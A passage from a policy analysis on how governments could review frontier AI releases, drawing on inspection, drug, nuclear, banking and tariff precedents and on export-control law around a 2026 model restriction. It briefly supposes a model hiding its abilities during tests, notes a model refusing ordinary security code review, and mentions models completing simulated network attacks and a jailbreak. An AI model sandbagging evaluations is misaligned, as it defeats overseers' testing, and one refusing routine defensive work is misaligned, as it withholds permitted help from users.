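The two sets of figures measure slightly different things, because the American percentages ignore all the regulations that both teams thought a home had met. Suppose two teams check 1,000 rules, each cites 20 violations, and they have five in common. They agree on 97 per cent of the rules but on only 14 per cent of the violations that either cited. Ignoring the regulations met probably exaggerates the gap between the countries, but it doesn't account for all of it. The Australian raters agreed about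 failures as often as about passes. When researchers in Wisconsin had teams rate American homes on just 11 criteria, they obtained a coefficient of 0.78.

Braithwaite and Braithwaite watched more than 100 inspections to find out why. Nobody could keep a thousand rules in mind. American inspectors forgot many completely, and one said they used about 10 per cent repeatedly. Inspectors tended to form a general view of what was wrong and then look for a regulation to cite, so the number of violations depended on how hard they looked. One team passed a home on every dietary rule because its food problems were too serious to check in the time available. More rules therefore gave inspectors more discretion, because they could choose which to enforce.

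Australian teams could discuss every standard, list the evidence for and against, and explain each rating to the home's managers. They also had no set procedure for collecting evidence and relied heavily on what residents told them. The study describes this as an advantage, because an inspector could follow up whatever looked suspicious. American managers had learned to satisfy the set procedures, for example by wheeling sleeping residents into activities that inspectors would count.

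The people under inspection understood the standards too. When 410 Australian directors of nursing rated their own nursing homes soon after an inspection, they agreed with the inspectors on an average of 92 per cent of ratings. Some may have picked up the inspectors' views during the visit, but 93 per cent of directors had taken a course on the standards, and industry groups had helped to write them.

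A government reviewing AI models could not count on that shared understanding at first, because frontier models are few and differ from one another, whereas Australian inspectors had many similar homes to learn from. The study also measured agreement only within states and reported a suspicion of serious inconsistency between them. CAISI and the NSA could read the same standard differently, as inspectors trained in Sydney and Melbourne may have. The study is better evidence against a very long rulebook than against one published test with a pass mark, since two reviewers would have little room to apply such a test differently.

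### What deadlines did to drug reviews

A legislature can give developers a deadline for decisions much more easily than it can make those decisions consistent. Since 1992 the FDA has collected fees from drug companies and promised faster reviews in return. It aims to decide 90 per cent of applications by a deadline, which by 2008 was ten months for most drugs and six months for priority drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

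The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn, reported in the New England Journal of Medicine in March 2008 that drugs the FDA approved just before a deadline later had more safety problems than other drugs. The FDA found mistakes in the study's data, and Carpenter published a correction in July. According to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*, the original study found that 14 per cent of drugs approved near the deadline were later withdrawn or given the FDA's most severe warning, compared with 3 per cent of the others, and the corrected figures were 15 and 5 per cent.

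Carpenter admitted missing four or five warnings, and said the FDA's own records were missing "a whole bunch". Such errors matter because the counts are small. The corrected percentages amount to about 13 of 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 11 of 226 others.

In a larger study, *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found clear bunching. They estimated the chance that the FDA would approve a drug in a given month if it had not already done so. With a six-month deadline, that chance was about eight times as high in the sixth month as in the fourth, and about twelve times as high as in the eighth. Priority drugs submitted before the deadlines existed showed no such peak. For ordinary drugs, the peak came in the twelfth month under a 12-month deadline, then moved to the tenth when the deadline did. That shift is hard to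 explain by anything except the deadline.

The evidence on safety is weaker. Carpenter and colleagues found that approval in the last two months before a deadline roughly tripled the odds of a severe new warning and multiplied the odds of a safety withdrawal by almost seven. They suspect that officials had too little time to settle the label and plan how to manage known risks. Another possible explanation is that drugs with worrying data take longer to review, but in that case drugs approved after the deadline should have more safety problems too. Schick, Lanthier and FDA economist Clark Nardinelli disputed the result in *Time Enough for Safety*. After correcting what they considered errors in the data and allowing for other differences between the drugs, they found no robust or statistically significant link.

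Removing official deadlines might not stop regulators from rushing either. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* reports that drug approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, and that drugs approved at those times have more adverse effects.

### A 30-day window for models

A 30-day limit on model reviews would probably cause decisions to bunch just before the deadline as well. The last two months of a ten-month drug review are a fifth of the total, and the same share of a 30-day review is six days. In those six days, officials might have to settle which safeguards a developer must keep, who can have access, and how the developer will report problems after release.

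If a model is approved automatically unless reviewers refuse it within 30 days, the developer knows when it will get an answer but has less idea what the answer will be. Reviewers might notice on day 27 that the model may be hiding its abilities during tests, and need ten days to find out. They would then have to let it through or refuse it on a suspicion. The voluntary window in Order 14409 avoids this choice only because the government has no decision to make when the 30 days end.

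Officials can also evade a deadline. Frances Kelsey of the FDA had 60 days to act on the thalidomide application, and she kept restarting the clock by declaring the application incomplete. Her delays saved many children, but they also show that a deadline means little if the agency decides when the clock starts. Missing a deadline can slow a review further, because the FDA has less reason to hurry a drug that no longer counts towards its annual target.

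Abolishing the limit would not help developers much, even if most reviews became quicker. An agency might finish nine reviews in ten within 12 days and take 90 days over the tenth. Its average would be about 20 days, shorter than a fixed 30, but a developer that wants to be 95 per cent sure of its launch date would have to allow the full 90. A 30-day limit with a single extension of 15 days, for which officials would have to give written reasons, might work better. The developer could plan on 45 days at most, and the reviewers in the example could finish their test.

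### Nuclear rules written for one kind of reactor

A developer can rely on a detailed rule only if its product resembles the one the drafters had in mind. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission inherited its main licensing rules from the Atomic Energy Commission, which issued them in 1956. They are designed around reactors cooled by ordinary water. Such detailed requirements may be inappropriate or inapplicable to other designs, according to the National Academies' *Laying the Foundation for New and Advanced Nuclear Reactors* (2023). For example, a rule about keeping the core covered with water makes little sense for a reactor cooled by helium.

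Developers of other reactors therefore had to negotiate exemptions from the same rules that specified what some companies had to build. An official of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, told Federal News Network that companies had to fit new technologies into the old process and that the NRC had not explained well how to do it.

X-energy, which is developing a helium-cooled reactor, began talking to the NRC in 2018, according to the American Nuclear Society's *X-energy, Dow apply to build an advanced reactor project in Texas*. It applied for a construction permit in 2025, under the old rules. In those years the company also had to design the reactor and find a site, so the rules can't account for the whole delay. Utility Dive reported that the formal review was planned to take 18 months, compared with a typical 36, and that X-energy attributed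 the shorter schedule partly to the long discussions beforehand. The poor fit may thus have delayed developers more before they applied than afterwards. The NRC also had difficulty hiring and keeping the people it needed, according to GAO.

In March 2026 the NRC issued Part 53, an alternative set of rules for any type of reactor. According to the NRC (2026), Part 53 relies more on analysis of each design's risks, and applicants who use it will no longer need exemptions from requirements meant for water-cooled reactors. The rules are optional and took effect on April 29 (Hogan Lovells, *NRC finalizes new licensing framework for advanced reactors*, 2026).

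It is too early to say whether Part 53 has made licensing faster. The NRC (2026) has since announced its third construction permit of the year for an advanced reactor. But even X-energy's accelerated review was due to take 18 months, so rules only a few months old probably had little effect on these permits.

The greater flexibility also leaves applicants with more to work out. Slides from the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), an industry group, describe the guidance on one permitted method of analysing risk as still a draft. The rules also keep changing. Patel (2026) reported in *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* that the NRC proposed another overhaul, 553 pages long, in July. By October the NRC was amending Part 53 to let applicants make more use of earlier safety reviews by the Energy and War departments. That change should help some developers, but a company that takes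 years to prepare an application also needs to know which rules will apply when it finishes.

People who write AI rules face a similar choice. A rule that prescribes how to filter a chatbot's answers may not suit the next model if it mainly operates a computer. A rule that limits what an attacker can achieve with the model would last longer, but developers would need guidance on how to show they had met it.

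### The same drug law under new officials

An open standard can cover new products without amendment, but new officials can also change what it requires. In 2025, for example, Congress did not rewrite the FDA's basic tests of safety and effectiveness, but the agency's leadership changed, and its drug centre had three different heads between late October and December.

The biotechnology company uniQure had planned to seek approval for a gene therapy for Huntington's disease by comparing treated patients with records of similar untreated patients. It said in November 2025 that the FDA no longer agreed that this comparison could provide the main evidence, although the company had shared its plan for the analysis in advance. In February 2026 Moderna announced that the agency had refused to review its new flu vaccine because of the older vaccine it had used for comparison in its trial. Moderna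 said that officials had earlier called that choice acceptable. The FDA agreed to review the new vaccine about a week later, after Moderna revised its application.

These are the companies' accounts, and the new officials may have had good scientific reasons. A regulator that could never raise its demands would be stuck with its predecessors' mistakes. But when the reviewer changes, a company can't rerun a trial that took years. The Supreme Court offers only limited help. In 2025 it rejected a claim that the FDA had unfairly changed its requirements for e-cigarettes.

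Some changes favoured applicants. In February 2026 the FDA's leaders said that one good trial with supporting evidence would normally be enough, whereas companies had usually expected to need two. This helps companies about to start trials, but not competitors that have just paid for a second one. The agency also published more than 200 past rejection letters in 2025, so companies can see how officials have applied the standard. Published reasons like these would be especially useful to AI developers, who have few past decisions to study.

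### Customers who lost access in June

An unpredictable review also harms people who never deal with the reviewer. When Anthropic shut off Fable 5 and Mythos 5, companies and public bodies in allied countries had no notice and no claim under their contracts, according to *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026). Two weeks later, customers outside OpenAI's small group of partners had to wait for GPT-5.6. The total cost of the two interventions isn't known, but the surprise probably increased it.

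A hypothetical company that loses $100,000 for each day without its main model would lose $1.8 million in an 18-day suspension. If paying $300,000 a year to keep a second supplier ready would prevent that loss, the expense is worthwhile once the yearly chance of a suspension exceeds one in six. With a month's notice, the company could arrange a replacement only when it needed one and save the $300,000 in all other years. Advance notice therefore makes a suspension cheaper for customers, even if it lasts just as long.

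HSF Kramer advises companies to review their contracts and contingency plans, and warns that is-informed letters make the rules more volatile. The firm also notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' citizenship. Citizenship data could let the company keep serving Americans during another restriction on foreigners, but it would not help Legion's Canadian staff.

Customers abroad can reduce the risk of losing access by using open-weight models, which no government can switch off once the customer has a copy. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend this, along with negotiated guarantees of access, but open-weight models may be less capable. In a British and American government assessment they cite, Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July, completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts. The strongest closed models, tested with their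 safeguards disabled, succeeded six or seven times. A security team that switched to Kimi K3 would probably find fewer flaws in its own network. Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks, so a restriction intended to keep dangerous capabilities from foreigners could push some of them towards a less protected model.

### What each approach can supply

| What the developer wants to know | A few precise tests | A long, detailed rulebook | A broad standard |
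|---|---|---|---|
| The criterion | Yes, until officials revise the tests | Yes for familiar products; others may need exemptions | Only roughly, until officials have explained enough decisions |
| The date | Only with a deadline | Only with a deadline | Only with a deadline |
| That like cases get like treatment | Usually, if officials cannot waive the result | Less than the wording suggests | Yes, if reviewers share training and explain their ratings; otherwise it depends on who holds office |

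For frontier AI, a few published tests would give developers the most predictability soonest. Developers could also design a model to pass them, which is the benefit in Kaplow's cost comparison. A broad standard could eventually become just as predictable, as Australia's standards for nursing homes did, but reviewers would need years of similar cases and stable leadership. Neither approach protects customers from a sudden restriction unless the law also requires notice, with a narrow exception for emergencies.

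## Which approach better resists capture and favouritism

A review could be predictable and still unfair, for example if everyone knew that companies close to the president always passed. Capture is when companies get a regulator to serve their interests, and favouritism is when politicians use the regulator to help some companies and hurt others. A defence against one can be useless against the other, since an agency that the president cannot control may still be too friendly with the industry.

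### What companies want from a regulator

Most theories of capture start from the economist George Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and that it mainly serves them. Stigler also argued that industries often prefer restrictions on competitors to cash, because a subsidy attracts newcomers who want a share, whereas a limit on entry keeps them out. When he wrote, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not let a new trunk airline start since its creation in 1938. An approval power over AI models could restrict entry in the same way.

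Fixed criteria do not prevent this kind of capture, and one of Stigler's main examples was state weight limits for trucks. In the early 1930s, Texas and Louisiana let a truck carry 14,000 pounds if it served only one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the trains. Inspectors had almost no discretion in applying these limits, but the limits themselves favoured the railways. Across the country, states tended to allow heavier trucks where farmers owned more of them, where roads were better, and where railways mostly carried freight over long distances and so faced less of a threat from trucks. These three factors account for about half the variation in the limits for four-wheel trucks.

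### Leaving officials less to sell

Laffont and Tirole (1991), in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making*, asked how a government can protect itself against capture. In their model, Congress regulates a company through an agency. The company knows whether its costs are low, the agency sometimes finds out, and Congress relies on the agency's report. A company with low costs makes more money if Congress doesn't know, so it has a reason to reward the agency for claiming to have found nothing. The reward could be a bribe, the prospect of a job, or an end to public criticism of the agency.

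Let *Δ* be what the company gains from the agency's silence, and suppose it has to spend 1 + *λ* dollars to give officials a benefit worth one dollar to them. The most it can offer is then

*Δ* / (1 + *λ*).

Congress can reward the agency for reports unfavourable to a company by offering more than the company would pay to prevent them. Because these rewards cost money, it also makes sense to reduce how much the company gains from influencing the agency's reports. Making decisions depend less on those reports does this, and it also reduces the agency's discretion as Laffont and Tirole measure it.

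In the earlier example, release on time is worth $500 million to the developer, and safeguards cost $100 million. Suppose *λ* is 9. If an alarming report would lead to a refusal, the developer can offer officials favours worth up to $50 million to keep quiet. If the report could lead only to an order to add the safeguards, the developer can offer at most $10 million. If the report would change nothing, the developer has no reason to offer anything, but the government also has no reason to employ a reviewer.

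Laffont and Tirole's model leaves out much of what worries people about AI reviews. It assumes that Congress wants what is best for the public, which they call an oversimplification. It also assumes that the agency can hide evidence but not invent it, so a developer could pay the agency to conceal a danger, but a rival could not pay it to report a false one. The model doesn't cover a president who wants to punish a company whose AI model is safe.

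### The same banks under different examiners

Banking offers unusually good evidence on what happens when different officials apply the same criteria. Since the 1990s, state and federal examiners have taken turns inspecting many American banks every 12 or 18 months, rating them from 1 (good) to 5 (bad). *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) compared the ratings that each bank received from 1996 to 2010. Because the schedule was fixed in advance, a bank could not choose the more lenient examiner, and federal examiners were no more likely than state ones to arrive in a bad year.

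Federal examiners made 62 per cent of the downgrades, and state examiners made more of the upgrades. A typical bank's rating therefore got worse after a federal visit and partly recovered after a state one. The gap appeared in all six parts of the rating but was widest for management quality, which Agarwal and colleagues thought left the most room for discretion.

Corruption does not seem to explain the state examiners' leniency. If they had been lenient in the hope of a job at a bank, more of them should have moved into finance in the lenient states, but fewer did. States tended to be more lenient when their economies were weak or their examiners were poorly trained. When a state's unemployment was one standard deviation higher, the gap between its examiners and the federal ones was about 50 per cent wider. State officials apparently worried about local jobs and lending. A reviewer of AI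 models in the Commerce Department, which also promotes American business, could feel a similar pressure even if no one offered a favour.

The federal examiners were not necessarily right, although states with a wider gap had more bank failures, and a bank on which the two sides had disagreed in this direction was more likely to get into serious trouble later. Agarwal and colleagues do not treat this as proof that leniency caused the trouble. The study also covers only banks that had scored 1 or 2 at their last inspection, and every part of the rating involves some judgement. It therefore shows that shared criteria did not make the examiners agree, but not how much better a mechanical test would have done.

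### Donations and tariff exemptions

Exemptions from the first Trump administration's 2018 and 2019 tariffs on Chinese goods provide evidence of favouritism. Importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt a product. The published criteria were broad: whether the tariff would severely harm American interests, whether substitutes were available outside China, and whether the product was strategically important to China.

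Fotak, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants*, matched 7,015 exemption applications from listed companies to the companies' political donations in the 2016 election cycle, made before anyone knew about the tariffs. Officials approved 14.6 per cent of the applications. A company whose donations to Republicans were one standard deviation higher, relative to its size, was 3.9 percentage points more likely to be approved. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered the chance of approval by 3.4 points. Having a substitute available, one of the official criteria, lowered it by about as much.

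BNN Bloomberg's *Donations Improved Odds of Avoiding Trump Tariffs, Study Finds* (2024) reports that $35,000 in donations to Republicans raised a company's chance of winning a tariff exemption by 3.9 percentage points. An approval added about $51 million to the market value of a median company. If both figures applied to the same company, $35,000 would have bought an expected gain of roughly $2 million on a single application.

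Companies do not donate at random, so something else could link donations to approvals. Fotak and colleagues allowed for differences in state, industry and number of employees. The results for donations remained, though a similar result for spending on lobbyists became statistically insignificant in several of these tests. The penalty for supporting Democrats is especially hard to explain innocently, because it should not have appeared if donors only had better access and explained their cases better. The researchers acknowledge in a brief for the Cato Institute that their findings concern a single administration.

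They also examined exemptions from the steel and aluminium tariffs of 2018, which another department handled.

| | Chinese goods | Steel and aluminium |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided | The US Trade Representative alone | The Commerce Department, with other agencies |
| Oversight | None that was effective, according to Fotak and colleagues | An inspector general |
| Applications studied | 7,015 | 14,671 |
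| Approved | 14.6 per cent | Just under 89 per cent |
| Link with donations | Donors to Republicans did better, donors to Democrats worse | None found |

Fotak and colleagues credit the steel result to better oversight and more transparency. That may be right, but when officials approve almost nine applications in ten, a company has much less to gain from favours, as Laffont and Tirole would predict. Publication alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because the applications for Chinese goods were online too. Officials used judgement in both programmes, so the comparison is better evidence about supervising discretion than about replacing it with rules.

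Nobody could repeat this study on AI releases. With 24 releases a year, a bias of 3.9 percentage points would change about one decision a year, and no statistical test could distinguish that from chance. Anyone who suspected favouritism would have to look at the reasons for individual decisions.

### Who writes the rules

Fixing the criteria in advance moves much of the lobbying to the drafting stage. OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework on June 2, the same week Altman met congressional leaders, according to the Institute for Security and Technology. Anthropic also published one and is helping to draft the jailbreak severity scale. Legislators can hardly avoid consulting these companies, because they know more about their models than anyone else does. But a company can present a precaution it already takes as the minimum for everyone.

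Even a useful rule can protect large companies if it is expensive to follow. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) summarises examples from the economist Sam Peltzman, including the cost of proving that a drug is safe and the 2010 banking rules, which drove many small banks out of business. A hypothetical compliance bill of $10 million would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 20 per cent for one that earns $50 million.

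When Amodei proposed in June that the government should be able to block dangerous models, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that critics would accuse Anthropic of trying to lock in its own dominance. Sacks had already accused the company in October 2025 of running a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Anthropic's framework answers part of the charge because it applies only to developers with large AI revenue or spending, so a small start-up would have no obligations. But the burden would be heaviest, relative to size, for a challenger that had just grown large enough to be covered, which is probably the kind of company Anthropic has most reason to fear.

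The framework would also let an agency block Anthropic's own models, so it would not purely benefit the company. A company's self-interest is a good reason to work out who would be worse off under its proposal, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The largest companies also don't always get the most favourable treatment from government. Stigler found that when the government allocated oil import quotas in 1959, the smallest refiners received quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily input, while the largest received 3.8 per cent.

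Special treatment is harder to win through general rules than through case-by-case decisions. A company that wants a rule to favour it has to argue for a text that will also apply to its rivals, who can read it and object under notice and comment, whereas it can ask privately for a favour in its own case. Published criteria should therefore protect better against favouritism than against capture by the industry's leaders.

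### Who checks compliance

The certification of the Boeing 737 MAX shows how a company can gain influence over a review without changing the rules. The FAA lets some of a manufacturer's employees certify on its behalf that parts of a design comply with its regulations, and Boeing's employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX. The aircraft had new software that could push its nose down after a faulty reading from a single sensor, and Boeing made the software considerably more powerful during development. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA group that decided what pilots needed to know about the software. The group left the software out of its report on pilot training.

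In an internal Boeing survey cited in a House committee's 2020 report, 39 per cent of respondents who did the FAA's work at the company had perceived potential "undue pressure". The FAA delegates because it lacks the staff to check every part itself and the manufacturer knows the design best. Both reasons apply to AI, and CAISI's budget makes the staff shortage worse.

A published pass mark would offer little protection if the developer ran the test and reported its own score. The government could repeat a random sample of the tests and every test the model nearly failed. Developers would also need to tell the government when they substantially changed a model after testing, since the FAA's trouble began partly with a system that the manufacturer expanded after officials first heard about it.

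### Unequal access in 2026

Large developers have already had an advantage over small ones with the White House's unpublished framework. AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* names Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies that would learn its details. The Next Web reported that officials largely left smaller and open-source developers out of the briefings.

The White House said that it had finished the framework before it briefed the companies on August 4, so the briefing itself probably didn't change the text. The companies may have influenced earlier drafts, but the public record doesn't show that they did, so the briefing isn't proof of capture. It still gives those companies an advantage, because a developer that knows what officials will ask for can prepare its tests and safeguards months ahead, while a competitor has to guess. Publishing the framework would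 remove that advantage at once, even if the White House withheld the test questions.

Officials can also favour some customers over others. They reportedly approved GPT-5.6's early users one by one, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list of organisations that could use Mythos 5. For a security company, getting the best model a few weeks before its competitors could be worth a great deal. The Center for American Progress gives two hypothetical examples: officials accept the Republican National Committee as a trusted partner before an election but turn down the Democratic one, and a president delays a model while clearing a competitor in which his family has invested. The government has published no criteria for choosing partners, so outsiders could not easily tell if something similar happened. A short rule, such as priority for organisations that run power grids or maintain widely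 used software, would make an odd choice much easier to spot.

### The dispute over Anthropic's treatment

Critics suspect that the administration restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 partly to punish Anthropic. The Pentagon had already labelled the company a supply-chain risk after a dispute over military uses of its models, and Anthropic is fighting that decision in court. Elly Rostoum, writing for the think tank CEPA, argues that the administration increases the pressure whenever Anthropic declines a request.

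The White House gives a different account, calling the restrictions "a last resort" after "a highly credible trusted partner" had raised concerns. That partner, Amazon, both competes with Anthropic and owns part of it. As a competitor, Amazon might exaggerate a flaw, but as an investor it would lose money if the government shut down Anthropic's best product, so it is unclear whether exaggerating would serve its interests.

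Anthropic showed the research behind the complaint to Katie Moussouris, a well-known security expert, who concluded that the controls harmed American cybersecurity. In that research, Fable 5 refused to review some code for security flaws but agreed to fix it, which is ordinary defensive work. But Anthropic chose Moussouris, and its own later review found the one case of exploit code.

The evidence on motive is mixed. Officials took no action against weaker models with the same ability, and one official complained about Anthropic's attitude, which fits retaliation. But they also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 and lifted Anthropic's restrictions after 18 days. The Center for American Progress, a severe critic of the administration, accepts that the action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Officials could also have had a real security concern and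 acted on it more quickly because they disliked the company.

A published criterion requiring comparison with other public models would have made the motive easier to judge. Without one, even an official who acted in good faith cannot easily prove it.

### Published reasons and independent heads

Written reasons help most when officials have to compare each decision with earlier ones. Officials could cite "diversion risks" to justify almost any decision, but it would be much harder to invent an explanation of why Fable 5 needed a licence and a rival model did not. The tariff programme suggests that openness alone is not enough, because investors seem to have partly anticipated the advantage of well-connected companies and officials carried on anyway. Someone outside the agency, such as an inspector general or a court, has to be able to act on what they find in the reasons.

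Congress used to be able to shield regulators from the president by forbidding their removal without good cause. The Supreme Court largely ended that protection on June 29, 2026, when it held in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by six votes to three, that the president may remove members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, overruling a 1935 precedent. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court regards issuing regulations for private companies, judging cases within an agency and suing in the government's name as executive powers. An AI regulator would probably need all three. On the same day, the Court upheld removal protection for the Federal Reserve's governors because of the Fed's "distinct historical tradition", which a new AI agency would not have.

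Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority vote before an agency acts. Suppose a commission has five members, no more than three from one party, and needs four votes to block a model. The president's party could not block one alone. If the president dismissed both members from the other party, the commission could not block any model until the Senate confirmed at least one replacement.

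That paralysis would let even a dangerous model through if developers may release models unless the commission objects, but it would block every model if each one needs four votes for approval. The Congressional Research Service notes that such agencies generally act more slowly, and the delay could be serious after a sudden discovery like the June jailbreak.

Independence also does little about capture. The Civil Aeronautics Board was an independent commission, and it still kept new airlines out for decades.

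### Rotating examiners or using two at once

Governments sometimes rotate examiners so that none grows too close to a company, but the banking study by Agarwal and colleagues suggests some caution. Before the rotation began, state and federal examiners had both overseen these banks every time. The study compared the banks with similar ones whose supervision hadn't changed, over the two years before and after the switch. Under rotation, banks got better ratings and held slightly less capital, which suggests that supervision had become more lenient. The banks also saved money on paperwork, which was the purpose of the change. Some appeared to adjust their accounts shortly before a federal visit.

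Those banks alternated between agencies with different interests. The study did not test rotating individuals within one agency, which might work better. For AI, rotation would also waste knowledge, because few people can evaluate a frontier model well and a newcomer would need time to learn how a developer's safeguards work.

Two bodies could instead test each important model separately and record their conclusions before they confer, as the Australian inspectors and the study's nurse did in nursing homes. This would cost more than a single review, but a company or a politician would have to influence both bodies to be sure of the result. Britain and the United States both reviewed Fable 5 before its release, according to CEPA. An American president cannot dismiss British officials, though they have interests of their own.

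## Whether the executive has the legal power to hold back a model

Government reviewers cannot keep an American model off the market unless the law gives somebody the power to do so. A federal agency has only the powers Congress gives it by statute. The president also has some powers directly from the Constitution, but they seldom extend to running private businesses. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled against President Truman, who had seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. No statute allowed the seizure, and Congress had earlier declined to authorize such seizures.

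An executive order can only direct how officials use powers they already have, so Executive Order 14409 could not have created an approval power even if Trump had left out the disclaimer about licensing. The limited release of GPT-5.6 didn't test those powers, because OpenAI agreed to a request, and officials need no statute to make one. The June 12 letter is the best test of what existing law allows, because it was a command backed by penalties.

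### The statute behind the June letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the government restrict exports that could harm national security, including products with both civilian and military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department bureau that Kessler heads, applies the Act through the Export Administration Regulations. It normally publishes a list of controlled items and the destinations for which each needs a licence. BIS can also require a licence for something not covered by the list by sending a company an "is-informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to keep chips and chipmaking equipment from particular customers in China, and has often followed them with public restrictions.

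Lutnick gave two legal grounds for the June letter, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a section of the Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was the regulation on military-intelligence uses, which lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries.

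Both grounds have gaps. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities give the government a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence, but finds no precedent for restricting every foreigner in the world on that basis. The section on emerging technologies applies to those that the government has identified through an interagency process, which must include public comment. The public record shows no such process for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and one seems unlikely because Kessler testified that other departments did not formally review the letter.

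Commerce could fix these faults by narrowing the restriction and following the right procedure. It would have more trouble showing that Anthropic had exported anything.

### Whether remote use is an export

When a programmer in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer goes to Canada. Under BIS's *§ 734.13 Export*, an export is a shipment or transmission of an item out of the United States, or the release of "technology" or source code to a foreigner inside the country. Lawyers call such a release a deemed export. "Technology" here means information needed to develop, produce or use a product. BIS's *§ 734.15 Release* defines a release as an inspection that reveals technology or source code to a foreigner, or a spoken or written exchange of either.

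The day before Bloomberg published the letter, the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) found the government's legal framework "facially plausible" in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. He distinguished three things Commerce might be trying to control.

| Target of the control | Whom it would reach | Main legal difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign employees with access to them | Customers never receive the weights |
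| Dangerous answers, such as help with a cyberattack | Foreign users who obtain those answers | The letter did not list any |
| All use of the model | Every foreign user | BIS has not treated remote use of software as an export |

The weights fit the regulations best, but controlling them would mainly lock out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to fix the problem. Commerce could also plausibly control dangerous answers, since sending one abroad could count as an export if it contains information needed to build or use a cyberweapon that BIS already controls. That would justify blocking those answers, but to block every answer, Rozenshtein reasoned, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop the dangerous ones. CAISI's reported view that the safeguards were extraordinarily strong would have made this hard to show in court.

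The Harvard Law Review essay is more sceptical, and its view deserves more weight because its author could read the letter. Lutnick restricted two named models, not particular answers, and did not say which controlled products the models would help anyone make. Users never see the weights, architecture or source code. BIS itself said in 2016 that potential access to technology does not by itself count as a release.

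The government's best reply is that distillation might eventually give a foreign laboratory much of what the weights would. In response, the essay compares distillation to reconstructing source code from object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An engineer can do this with much effort, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not a deemed export.

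This comparison works well for foreigners in the United States but less well for users abroad, because sending object code out of the country is an export. For users abroad, the dispute is over whether anything controlled crossed the border, since the model did not but a dangerous answer might have.

BIS's earlier advice also favours Anthropic. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that using cloud software remotely is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that companies have relied widely on these opinions, which were still on the bureau's website in June. BIS's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* bars anyone from treating an advisory opinion as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations, but that does little to help the bureau abandon its own advice that an activity was not covered.

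In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to let BIS regulate remote access, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee, according to Latham & Watkins. Its sponsor, Michael Lawler, said that existing controls "do not apply to remote access of items", according to the Congressional Record's *Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Gabe Amo, who led the debate for the Democrats, said more cautiously that current laws "do not explicitly cover" remote access. The House's decision to pass the bill suggests that BIS did not already have this power, but courts are wary of using a later bill to interpret an earlier statute, and some members may only have wanted to remove doubt.

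In November, BIS (2026) announced a rule on remote access to advanced chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes the rule as requiring a licence for chips in data centres that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and some other countries. Because BIS attached the requirement to the chips, it did not have to call remote use an export. The rule is therefore weak support for the June letter, which treated use of the model as what needed a licence.

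Even on the government's reading, export controls would give it a very incomplete power to approve releases. They restrict only foreigners, so a company that could verify which customers were American could release the same model to them. They also exclude published software, and that exclusion would probably cover an open-weight model that anyone may download. The Harvard Law Review essay suggests that Anthropic could have claimed the exclusion for Fable 5, but its customers could only use the model, not copy it. The law may therefore be weakest against open-weight releases, which are the hardest to reverse.

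### A lawsuit without a ruling

Legion, the customer that sued on June 23, could have obtained the first court decision on these questions. The San Jose company makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers. It told the court that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It asked a judge to set the directive aside and said it would seek a temporary order against enforcement.

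MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) reports that Legion argued Commerce had exceeded its authority under the Export Control Reform Act. Legion also argued that Fable 5 and its answers were informational materials, which Congress has protected from some economic sanctions. Export-control decisions are largely exempt from ordinary court review, so Legion's claim that officials had no power to act at all was especially important to its case.

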